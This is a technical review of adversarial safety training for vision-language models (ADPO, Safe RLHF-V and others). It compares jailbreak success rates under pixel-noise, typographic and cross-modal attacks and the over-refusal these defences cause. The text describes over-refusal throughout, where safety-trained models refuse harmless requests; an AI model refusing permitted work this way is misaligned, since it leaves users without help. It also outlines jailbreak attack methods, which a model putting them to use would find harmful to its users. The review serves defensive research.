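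Supervised tuning and plain DPO don't use a pixel search, so models trained with them haven't seen adversarial noise in training. On LLaVA-1.5, supervised tuning cut the rate for typographic attacks, which draw the request as text, from 22.2% to 0.5%. It cut the rate for MMPGDBlank, which computes noise for each request, only from 84.0% to 76.0%.

Plain DPO transferred much better, reaching 33.0% on the same attack. This may be because DPO trains directly against the harmful answer, which the pixel noise is meant to make likely. The amount of training may also matter, since the DPO model made ten passes through the data and the supervised model made two.

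AR-DPO, ADPO and ADPO-CoT are indistinguishable on LLaVA-1.5, where only one or two of 200 MMPGDBlank attacks succeeded against each. Seventeen succeeded against AT-DPO and 66 against plain DPO. This fits the view that most of the resistance comes from the adversarially trained reference stage.

On LLaVA-1.6, by contrast, 17 attacks succeeded against AR-DPO and 14 against plain DPO, so the robust reference alone gave no advantage. Only the two changes together brought the rate close to zero. Even zero successes out of 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

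Weng and colleagues also tested three other models:

| Model | MMPGDBlank: before → DPO → ADPO | Cross-modal: before → DPO → ADPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.0 → 6.0 → 1.5 | 6.3 → 0.0 → 0.0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 65.5 → 33.5 → 9.0 | 1.0 → 0.3 → 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.5 → 7.5 → 1.0 | 10.5 → 0.0 → 0.0 |

ADPO had the lowest attack success rate on pixel noise each time, but 18 of 200 attacks still worked on InternVL2. The cross-modal test, which is the closest to an unseen attack, can't distinguish the methods on these models because plain DPO had already brought the success rate to about zero. The evidence from that test therefore comes almost entirely from the two LLaVA models.

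To see why the attacks fail, Weng and colleagues plotted the internal activations of LLaVA-1.5 for plainly harmful requests, harmless ones, HarmBench requests, and HarmBench requests under pixel attack. Before safety training, the attack moved HarmBench requests towards the harmless cluster. The attacked requests stayed near the harmful cluster after ADPO, but not after supervised tuning. This suggests that ADPO helps the model still recognise a request as harmful when it is under attack. But the plots cover only pixel attacks, so they don't show whether this holds for typed jailbreaks.

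### Drawn and generated images

The multimodal test contains kinds of image that every method had in its training data. Weng and colleagues found that the undefended model failed on 55.1% of the test. This is similar to the result in *MultiTrust*, where LLaVA-1.5-7B failed on 90.0% of the drawn HarmBench requests, 55.5% of the FigStep samples and 47.0% of the MM-SafetyBench samples, an average of 59.8% when weighted by size. This gap is unremarkable, since Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the generated answer alone can change an attack's success rate by up to 30%.

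Adding an adversary also lowered the rate on these images, although they contain no optimised noise. The rate was 23.5% after DPO and 2.1% after ADPO on Qwen2.5-VL, 16.2% and 4.7% on InternVL2, and 5.1% and 4.0% on Qwen2-VL, where the difference is about five answers.

ESCO, a defence that needs no training, converts unsafe images into text before the model answers, so its effect depends on where the harmful content is. On LLaVA-1.5 it cut MMPGDBlank's success rate from 84.0% to 25.0%, presumably because the noise doesn't survive the conversion. On the cross-modal test it cut the rate only from 42.0% to 37.3%, since the harmful part was already text.

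Weng and colleagues also compared ADPO-trained models with three commercial ones, which newer versions have since replaced. On the multimodal test, the attack success rate was 25.6% for GPT-4o, 13.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 52.1% for Gemini 2 Pro, against 4.7% or less for four models trained with ADPO. They say the ADPO models had consistently lower rates than the commercial ones. This is true of the average over the three *MultiTrust* tests but not of the cross-modal test, where the rate was 8.4% for LLaVA-1.6 with ADPO, 0.4% for GPT-4o and 0.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison also favours the ADPO models because they were trained on drawn and generated images shortly before the test.

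### Typed jailbreaks paired with pictures

On the cross-modal test, LLaVA-1.6 had a rate of 56.2% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 21.3% after AT-DPO, 8.4% after ADPO and 2.4% after AR-DPO. Perturbing pixels during training added little to DPO's protection against typed jailbreaks. The same was true for LLaVA-1.5, which had a rate of 9.6% after DPO and 9.1% after AT-DPO. The largest reductions came from ADPO and AR-DPO, which use an adversarially trained reference model.

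The 900 pairs combine only 50 different texts with 18 pictures, so the effective sample is smaller than 900. If a jailbreak text works, it may work with most of the pictures. ADPO's 8.4% on LLaVA-1.6 is about 76 pairs and AR-DPO's 2.4% is about 22, so the gap of 54 pairs could come from three texts. AR-DPO's lead over ADPO is therefore weak evidence that the perturbed loss does harm. The gap between ADPO and plain DPO is more convincing, because it is about 168 pairs and would take at least nine texts.

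Weng and colleagues attribute AT-DPO's weakness to its single-stage training, which perturbs only images and so may not generalise to attacks in the text. They think an adversarially trained reference model is better at recognising harmful meaning, even when it comes from the text. But that model's training also perturbs only images, so the perturbations alone can't explain the difference.

The extra supervised stage is another possible explanation, because it directly raises the probability of the refusal. AR-DPO and ADPO have two training stages, while AT-DPO has one. Running DPO after an ordinary supervised stage, with clean images, would show how much the adversary contributes, but Weng and colleagues don't report such a run.

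A model that refused everything would score zero on all five tests, even against new attacks. ADPO with a fixed refusal became more cautious with ordinary questions, so general caution could explain part of its success against typed jailbreaks. ADPO-CoT kept more of the model's general ability, and its cross-modal rate was 3.2% on LLaVA-1.5 and 3.4% on LLaVA-1.6, where it was lower than ADPO's. Blanket refusal is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

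The attack in this test comes mainly from the text, not the picture. *MultiTrust* reports that, for most VLMs, jailbreak texts succeeded less often with a picture than without one. Weng and colleagues give no results for the texts alone, though these would be an even clearer example of an attack outside the training data.

### Why training on internal activations failed

Perturbing activations instead of pixels was supposed to extend protection to text. The single-stage version, AT-DPO with perturbed activations, did badly even by the standard of plain DPO:

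| Method | LLaVA-1.5: MMPGDBlank | LLaVA-1.5: multimodal | LLaVA-1.5: cross-modal | LLaVA-1.6: MMPGDBlank | LLaVA-1.6: multimodal | LLaVA-1.6: cross-modal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no adversary | 33.0 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 27.1 |
| AT-DPO, pixels | 8.5 | 3.4 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 21.3 |
| AT-DPO, activations | 31.5 | 23.1 | 14.9 | 12.0 | 8.5 | 29.1 |

On LLaVA-1.5, its MMPGDBlank rate of 31.5% is practically the same as plain DPO's 33.0%, so the adversary did not help against pixel noise. Weng and colleagues suggest poor coverage of real attacks as one explanation, which makes sense for pixel noise. An image can change the model's activations only through the encoder and projector, whereas the training search can push the activations into states that no image would cause.

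Overfitting fits the multimodal result better than poor coverage does. Poor coverage doesn't explain why the model did much worse than after plain DPO (23.1% against 8.8%) on the multimodal images, which contain no optimised noise. The single-stage loss gives the trained model harmful requests only with disturbed activations, so the model may learn to refuse mainly when the disturbance is present.

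The two-stage versions avoided this problem on LLaVA-1.5, where ADPO with perturbed activations had a rate of 2.0% on MMPGDBlank and 0.0% on the multimodal test. The supervised stage probably made refusal likely enough in general to compensate. It did not compensate fully on LLaVA-1.6, where the same method had rates of 10.5% on MMPGDBlank and 24.9% on the cross-modal test. ADPO with perturbed pixels had a rate of 8.4% on the cross-modal test, so the variant designed to cover text did worse on typed jailbreaks than the one that only altered images.

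### Jailbreaks after preference training without an adversary

Wu and colleagues ran a larger test of whether ordinary preference data protect against jailbreaks. Their eight safety benchmarks include JailBreaKV, a set of jailbreak attacks on VLMs. The table gives the share of answers that their judge rated harmless. Each preference run starts from the supervised model.

| Training | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
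|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.50 | 72.50 | 60.00 |
| Supervised tuning | 54.29 | 62.86 | 63.21 |
| then RLHF-V | 57.86 | 65.36 | 61.07 |
| then MM-RLHF | 82.86 | 79.29 | 66.43 |
| then SPA-VL | 82.14 | 85.36 | 84.29 |
| then BeaverTails-V | 76.79 | 87.14 | 73.93 |
| then ContraSafe-VL | 85.00 | 86.07 | 79.64 |

Supervised tuning made Qwen2-VL much less safe on JailBreaKV but raised its score on each of the other seven benchmarks. On Hades, a set of jailbreaks that exploit images, its score rose from 33.20 to 93.87. Its average score rose from 71.49 to 87.14, so the average alone would not show the drop on JailBreaKV.

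Wu and colleagues don't explain the drop. Almost half of their data set is safe requests with helpful answers, and training on these may have made the model less likely to refuse oddly worded prompts. The drop doesn't occur in Qwen3-VL, which started lower.

Preference training then more than made up for the drop in most runs. Training on RLHF-V, whose labels concern hallucination, recovered little of it. The four safety-related or broader datasets raised Qwen2-VL's score to between 76.79 and 85.00, above that of the original model. None of these runs used an adversary.

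BeaverTails-V is the only set whose prompts deliberately include jailbreak strategies, which might have given it an advantage. It came first on InternVL3.5 but fourth on Qwen2-VL and third on Qwen3-VL. SPA-VL did best on Qwen3-VL, perhaps because many of its questions sound alarming, so a model trained on them refuses such wording more readily.

The JailBreaKV scores are all multiples of 1/280, which suggests 280 requests and a margin of error of about five points. Gaps such as the one between MM-RLHF and SPA-VL on Qwen2-VL are therefore too small to be meaningful. Wu and colleagues say they averaged results over three runs, but these scores may come from single runs, because averages of differing runs would rarely all be multiples of 1/280.

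A newer model is not necessarily safer against jailbreaks. Before any of this training, Qwen3-VL scored only 60.00 on JailBreaKV, well below the older Qwen2-VL, although it scored above 94 on the other seven benchmarks. Its high scores on direct harmful requests did not carry over to attacks designed to get past refusals.

### Stronger noise, other attacks and informed attackers

Weng and colleagues report one success rate per attack and don't show how it changes as the noise grows. They also don't state the noise limit used in training, so a reader can't tell whether the test noise exceeded it.

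Work on robust image encoders suggests that the noise limit matters. *VALD* (2026), a defence that checks images for signs of attack, includes a comparison with a version of the FARE encoder trained on noise up to a limit of 4. The model with FARE scored 0.672 on clean images. Under M-Attack it scored 0.671 at a limit of 8, twice its training limit, but only 0.517 at 16, four times that limit, while VALD fell from 0.702 to 0.673. These scores don't measure refusal, so they are only indirect evidence about ADPO.

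ADPO's tests also leave out text attacks optimised against the model. The jailbreak texts in *MultiTrust* were already in circulation. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025), which proposes a rival method of adversarial training, uses a broader set of tests that includes two kinds of image noise, FigStep, an optimised text suffix and jailbreak prompts generated by a genetic algorithm.

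*Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) goes further, with a method that trains against text and image attacks together and focuses on the projector to save computation. For a model trained this way, typed jailbreaks would no longer be an unseen attack. Which attacks are unseen depends on the defence, so a fixed list of tests can't measure performance on unseen attacks for every method.

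Attackers who know the defence are a harder test, and defences against adversarial examples have often looked strong until attackers adapted to them. *PDA* (2026), for example, studies a defence that randomly rephrases and splits up the user's question. An ordinary PGD attack optimises the image against one random version of the question, so it may fail only because the model then receives a different version. *PDA* therefore adds attacks that target the random steps. Its tests measure accuracy on visual tasks, not refusal of harmful requests.

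ADPO has no random step, so an attacker with the trained weights can compute exact gradients. Both pixel attacks in the tests use them, if Weng and colleagues optimised the images separately against each trained model. Images made for the original model would be a much weaker test. An informed attacker could also pursue a different goal from the one ADPO trained against, or combine image noise with a typed jailbreak. No published test of ADPO appears to cover either case.

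Shared test beds now make such comparisons easier. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) combines 13 attacks and 15 defences on one platform and scores answers for harmfulness, relevance to the request and level of detail. *MMJailBench* (2026) uses 272 harmful goals and varies, one at a time, the prompt's wording, the image's content and the channel that carries the instruction. Testing ADPO this way could distinguish a model that resists a new kind of attack from one that was trained on attacks through the same channel.

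## What safety training costs in helpfulness

Attack success rates count only harmful answers, so a model can lower them by refusing more often. This can make the model less useful for ordinary questions and lead to over-refusal, where it refuses harmless requests because they look dangerous.

### Why one label cannot express two aims

Ji and colleagues argue that helpfulness and safety partly conflict, so a labeller can't represent both in a single ranking. A bare refusal does no harm but gives the user nothing. To rank it against other answers, a labeller has to decide how much safety matters relative to helpfulness. Wu and colleagues make that decision explicit when they rank answers for ContraSafe-VL:

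$$S(y) = w\,\hat{h}(y) + (1-w)\,\hat{u}(y)$$

Here $\hat{h}$ and $\hat{u}$ are an answer's harmlessness and helpfulness scores, converted to a common scale. The weight $w$ is 0.8 for two of their models and 0.9 for Qwen3-VL.

The table shows how the weight can change the ranking. It uses invented scores for three answers to one harmful request, on the scales that Ji and colleagues use for their judge (−3 to 3 for safety and 0 to 3 for helpfulness).

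| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined, $w = 0.5$ | Combined, $w = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed harmful instructions | −2 | 3 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal with reasons and a safer alternative | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The harmful instructions rank higher than the bare refusal when $w$ is below 0.6 and lower when $w$ is above 0.6. DPO receives only this ranking, not the scores or the weight.

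A data set made up of harmful requests also contains no pair in which a refusal loses for being unnecessary. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that text models may reject harmless queries even when trained with correct safety labels. One explanation, from *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) and also for text models, is that a model trained to refuse harmful queries links refusal to their wording, including the harmless parts. If many harmful requests began with "what is the best way to", that phrase alone might make a refusal more likely.

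A model trained with ADPO could also learn to treat a picture of text as a reason to refuse. In ADPO's training data, harmful requests come with blank images or images with drawn text, while ordinary requests come from LLaVA's instruction data, whose images are mostly photographs.

### What ADPO costs on ordinary tasks

Weng and colleagues tested their models on four benchmarks of general ability. MMStar has 1,500 multiple-choice questions. OCRBench has 1,000 questions about text in images and is scored by the number of correct answers. GPT-4 grades the written answers for MM-Vet and LLaVABench. The table compares the original models with those trained by plain DPO, ADPO (which uses a fixed refusal) and ADPO-CoT (which uses reasoned refusals).

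| Model | Benchmark | Before | DPO | ADPO | ADPO-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MM-Vet | 29.9 | 28.9 | 24.2 | 29.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | OCRBench | 202 | 198 | 184 | 191 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | MM-Vet | 43.1 | 38.3 | 37.6 | 42.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | OCRBench | 500 | 489 | 433 | 491 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | MM-Vet | 64.7 | 63.6 | 53.9 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | OCRBench | 841 | 842 | 830 | 840 |
| InternVL2-8B | MM-Vet | 59.5 | 59.4 | 55.0 | 58.0 |
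| InternVL2-8B | OCRBench | 799 | 798 | 772 | 792 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MM-Vet | 63.4 | 64.2 | 56.6 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OCRBench | 873 | 862 | 868 | 869 |

ADPO scored lower than plain DPO in nine of the ten rows. On LLaVA-1.5, the MM-Vet score fell by 5.7 points with ADPO, about a fifth of the original score, and by 1.0 point with DPO. On LLaVA-1.6, the ADPO model answered 67 fewer OCRBench questions correctly than the original model, while the DPO model answered 11 fewer.

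MMStar scores stayed within about one point of the original on all five models. MMStar uses multiple-choice questions, which leave little room for refusal, so this suggests that the models kept most of their ability and lost points elsewhere by declining to answer. Weng and colleagues also think that the fixed refusal made the models too conservative.

The ADPO-CoT results support that explanation. This variant changes the chosen answers but still trains on perturbed images, and it recovered most of the lost points on eight of the ten rows. On LLaVA-1.6 it scored 491 on OCRBench, slightly above plain DPO. Adversarial images alone therefore can't account for most of the drop in helpfulness, and neither can the fixed refusal, because plain DPO used the same refusal and lost less. The drop seems to come from combining the two, perhaps because the perturbations keep the refusal loss high, which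 pushes the model harder towards its one stock answer.

The training stage that reduces helpfulness more differs between models. On LLaVA-1.5, using only the adversarially trained reference cut the MM-Vet score to 23.3, while perturbing only the DPO loss left it at 28.9, the same as plain DPO. The adversarially trained reference also gave LLaVA-1.5 most of its protection. On Qwen2-VL, perturbing the loss gave the lower score, 54.1, compared with 59.5 for the adversarially trained reference.

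A weaker search for adversarial examples sometimes avoids the loss of helpfulness. Replacing PGD with a single-step search in AT-DPO raised Qwen2-VL's MM-Vet score from 54.1 to 61.7, while attack success on pixel noise rose by one point. The trade-off was worse on InternVL2, where MM-Vet rose only from 56.7 to 58.4 and attack success rose by seven points.

### The weight on ordinary requests

ADPO's first stage also trains on ordinary requests, weighted by $\alpha$, so that the model can't do well by refusing everything.

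*Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* tests what happens without such a term. Its method, SafeMLLM, searches for harmful perturbations in the embeddings around the question, then trains the model to refuse despite them. A second loss, on ordinary image questions, protects general ability. The researchers trained three 13-billion-parameter models without this second loss and had GPT-4 Turbo score their answers to 100 harmless questions from 1 to 10.

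| Model | With the ordinary-task loss | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v4 | 6.81 | 2.10 |
| InstructBLIP | 7.34 | 1.97 |
| LLaVA | 7.45 | 7.29 |

They attribute the low scores to a large number of refusals. Adversarial training may have changed LLaVA little because its language model already had safety training.

Weng and colleagues set $\alpha$ where the curve for attack success crosses the curve for the false alarm rate on MM-Vet, which they call the false harm rate. This gave 30 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.6 for LLaVA-1.6, and they don't explain this fiftyfold difference between two similar models.

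The point where the attack success and false-alarm curves cross is a poor guide for choosing $\alpha$, because the curves use different vertical scales. In the plot for Qwen2-VL, the attack axis runs from about 3% to 7% and the false-alarm axis from about 2% to 4%, so the two rates are not equal where the curves meet. Rescaling either axis would move the crossing and change the chosen $\alpha$. A fixed limit on false alarms would avoid this problem, for example by choosing the $\alpha$ with the lowest attack success rate among those that keep false alarms below 2%.

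### Safe RLHF-V: safety as a constraint

Ji and colleagues' Safe RLHF-V trains a reward model on the helpfulness labels in BeaverTails-V and a separate cost model on the safety labels. It then trains the VLM to maximise reward while keeping cost below a limit.

Ji and colleagues train the reward model $R$ on the helpfulness labels with the Bradley-Terry loss, so that the more helpful answer in each pair scores higher.

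**The cost model.** The cost model $C$ scores harm, with higher values for more harmful answers. Writing $y_h$ for the more harmful answer and $y_s$ for the safer one, its loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log\sigma\big(C(y_h) - C(y_s)\big) - k\big[\log\sigma(s_h\,C(y_h)) + \log\sigma(s_s\,C(y_s))\big]$$

The label $s$ is +1 for an answer marked harmful and −1 for one marked safe, and $k$ sets the weight of the second part. The second part is necessary because the first depends only on the difference between costs. For a harmful answer and a safe one, costs of 1 and −1 give the same pairwise loss as costs of 5 and 3, about 0.13, but the second pair would mark both answers as harmful because both costs are positive. The two bracketed terms sum to a loss of 0.63 for the first pair and 3.06 for the second, so they push the boundary between safe and harmful towards zero.

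**The constraint.** The VLM should maximise the reward under a limit on the cost:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(y, x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(y, x) \le 0$$

As written, the limit applies to every answer, but in practice Ji and colleagues track a moving average of the cost, so many very safe answers can offset a few harmful ones.

**The multiplier.** A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ turns the constraint into a penalty:

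$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

$J_R$ and $J_C$ are the average reward and cost, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for harm. Training alternates between improving the model with $\lambda$ fixed and adjusting $\lambda$. Ji and colleagues also divide the combined loss by $1 + \lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ only helpfulness counts, at $\lambda = 1$ helpfulness and safety count equally, and at $\lambda = 4$ safety has 80% of the weight.

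**The bound.** The price changes according to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}_{[0,\,\nu_{\max}]}\big[\lambda - \eta\,(b - J_C)\big]$$

where $b$ is the allowed cost and $\eta$ the step size. Suppose $b = 0$, $\eta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$. An average cost of 2 raises $\lambda$ to 2, while an average cost of −1 lowers it to 0.5. If the upper limit $\nu_{\max}$ is 2, another round with a cost of 2 would give 3, and the projection brings it back to 2. Ji and colleagues call this limit the budget bound. They added it because simpler updates could make the VLM collapse. As $\lambda$ grows, the reward's share of the loss shrinks towards zero, and then nothing in the objective favours a useful answer over an empty one.

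Ji and colleagues report that the adjustable multiplier $\lambda$ rose quickly to its limit early in training, when the VLM's answers were still too harmful. It stayed there for a time, oscillated as the cost approached the threshold, and fell to zero once the answers met the constraint. When they tried fixed multipliers on Qwen2-VL, the results depended heavily on the chosen value, and in extreme cases the model produced gibberish. With the adjustable multiplier, the win rates for helpfulness and safety both stayed near 70% whatever the starting value.

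Ji and colleagues added a supervised term on ordinary instruction data to the training loss to preserve the model's general ability. The loss in ADPO's first stage also has such a term.

### What the constraint buys

The results are again win rates against the original model, as judged by GPT-4o, where 0.5 means no change. On BeaverTails-V, Safe RLHF-V gave LLaVA-1.5 a helpfulness win rate of 0.770 and a safety win rate of 0.579. DPO gave it a safety win rate of 0.793 when trained on the safety labels and 0.235 when trained on the helpfulness labels.

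| Test (LLaVA-1.5-7B) | DPO on safety labels: safety | Safe RLHF-V: safety | Safe RLHF-V: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-V | 0.793 | 0.579 | 0.770 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.766 | 0.720 | 0.774 |
| SPA-VL | 0.762 | 0.620 | 0.613 |
| VLGuard | 0.910 | 0.852 | 0.793 |
| VLSBench | 0.667 | 0.611 | 0.814 |

Safe RLHF-V improved both helpfulness and safety on every test, but DPO trained on the safety labels was safer each time. PPO trained on the safety labels is a closer comparison because Safe RLHF-V also uses PPO, and that PPO model reached 0.957 on BeaverTails-V. Safe RLHF-V does better than DPO trained on the helpfulness labels. On VLSBench, both won 0.814 of the helpfulness comparisons, but Safe RLHF-V won 0.611 of the safety comparisons and the DPO model won 0.441.

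The headline gains of 34.2% for safety and 34.3% for helpfulness are easy to misread. The helpfulness figure is probably a relative gain, equal to about 17 percentage points, because LLaVA-1.6's average helpfulness win rate over the five tests was 0.671, 34.3% above 0.5.

The helpfulness scores don't measure over-refusal, so a model could score well and still refuse harmless questions. All five tests come from safety research, and the judge ignores ethics when it rates helpfulness. GPT-4o probably also labelled the training pairs, which would favour models trained on its preferences.

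Treating safety as a separate constraint also takes more data. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model picked the more helpful answer 82.2% of the time, but the cost model picked the safer one only 54.5% of the time, barely better than chance. At 10,000 pairs the figures were 83.6% and 76.6%, and at 30,000 they were 86.3% and 80.4%. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of safety constraints. The cost model's 22-point jump between 5,000 and 10,000 pairs could also mean that the smallest run had not trained properly. Either way, a multiplier driven by the 5,000-pair cost model would penalise answers almost at random.

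### Over-refusal and the amount of data

Wu and colleagues measured over-refusal on harmless requests with sensitive pictures from two benchmarks, MOSSBench and VLSU, and had Gemma-4-31B identify the refusals. The table shows the averages for different amounts of ContraSafe-VL data. The safety score for the full set matches the one they report for Qwen2-VL-7B, so they probably used that model.

| Training examples | Safe answers to harmful requests (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
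|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87.90 | 4.06 |
| 5,000 | 91.35 | 5.01 |
| 10,000 | 93.21 | 7.02 |
| 20,000 | 95.85 | 8.86 |
| 30,000 | 96.73 | 8.46 |
| 50,000 | 96.40 | 7.21 |
| 53,101 (all) | 96.89 | 6.26 |

Up to 20,000 examples, safety rose by 8.0 points and over-refusal by 4.8. With more examples, safety rose by another point while over-refusal fell by 2.6. The changes are only a few points and have no error bars, but the steady rise and fall is unlikely to be pure chance.

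Wu and colleagues don't explain why the trend reversed. A model may learn to refuse more often before it learns which requests to refuse. The contrastive image pairs, which give one question a safe and an unsafe picture, may also contribute. If the researchers built the smaller sets by sampling single requests at random, most examples in those sets would have lost their partner, leaving few pairs for the image term. At 20,000 examples, only about 38% of the paired requests would still have had their partner. The number of updates also grew with the data, so longer training alone might explain the fall.

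Safety training can also reduce ability without causing refusals. On MathVision, whose visual mathematics problems should rarely look dangerous, Qwen3-VL scored 55.17 before training and 49.79 after the supervised stage. Preference training then lowered the score to 44.52 with MM-RLHF and 46.95 with SPA-VL, but raised it to 54.32 with ContraSafe-VL. Wu and colleagues report no significant degradation after training on their own data. The average over three ability tests supports this, as it was within a point of the original for two models and slightly higher for the third.

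### Whether label source or adversarial training changes over-refusal

No published multimodal experiment has shown that switching between human and AI labels changes over-refusal. Wu and colleagues plot over-refusal for models trained on preference sets with both kinds of label, but they don't report the numbers, and the sets differ in much more than their labels. In a text-only experiment by Mu and colleagues, human safety labels led to more over-refusal than AI-graded rules did, but the humans and the AI also had different labelling tasks.

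The evidence about adversarial training is suggestive but incomplete. Weng and colleagues didn't test ADPO on an over-refusal benchmark. They used the false harm rate to choose $\alpha$ but didn't report it for plain DPO and ADPO side by side. The falls in MM-Vet scores and their recovery with reasoned refusals are consistent with a rise in over-refusal, but poorer answers could also lower the scores. The SafeMLLM researchers removed the ordinary-task loss but didn't run the same training without an adversary, so training only on harmful requests, rather than the adversary, might have caused the refusals.

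*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on MOSSBench's harmless requests and on a harmful counterpart of each. Safety fine-tuning made the models refuse more of both. With a safety instruction in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL refused 40.3% of the harmless requests, more than it did after fine-tuning, and 89.8% of the harmful ones.

*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) reduced over-refusal by penalising it during training, using harmless control requests. Its method, SAFE-PRO, teaches a model to ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. The original model refused 24.6% of MOSSBench's harmless requests. Training without the penalty raised this to 33.5%, while training with it lowered the rate to 19.7%. SRPO, a competing safety method, had a refusal rate of 38.4%. SAFE-PRO also scored higher than SRPO (79.62 against 73.89) on MSSBench,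 which tests whether a model judges a request correctly given the situation in the picture.
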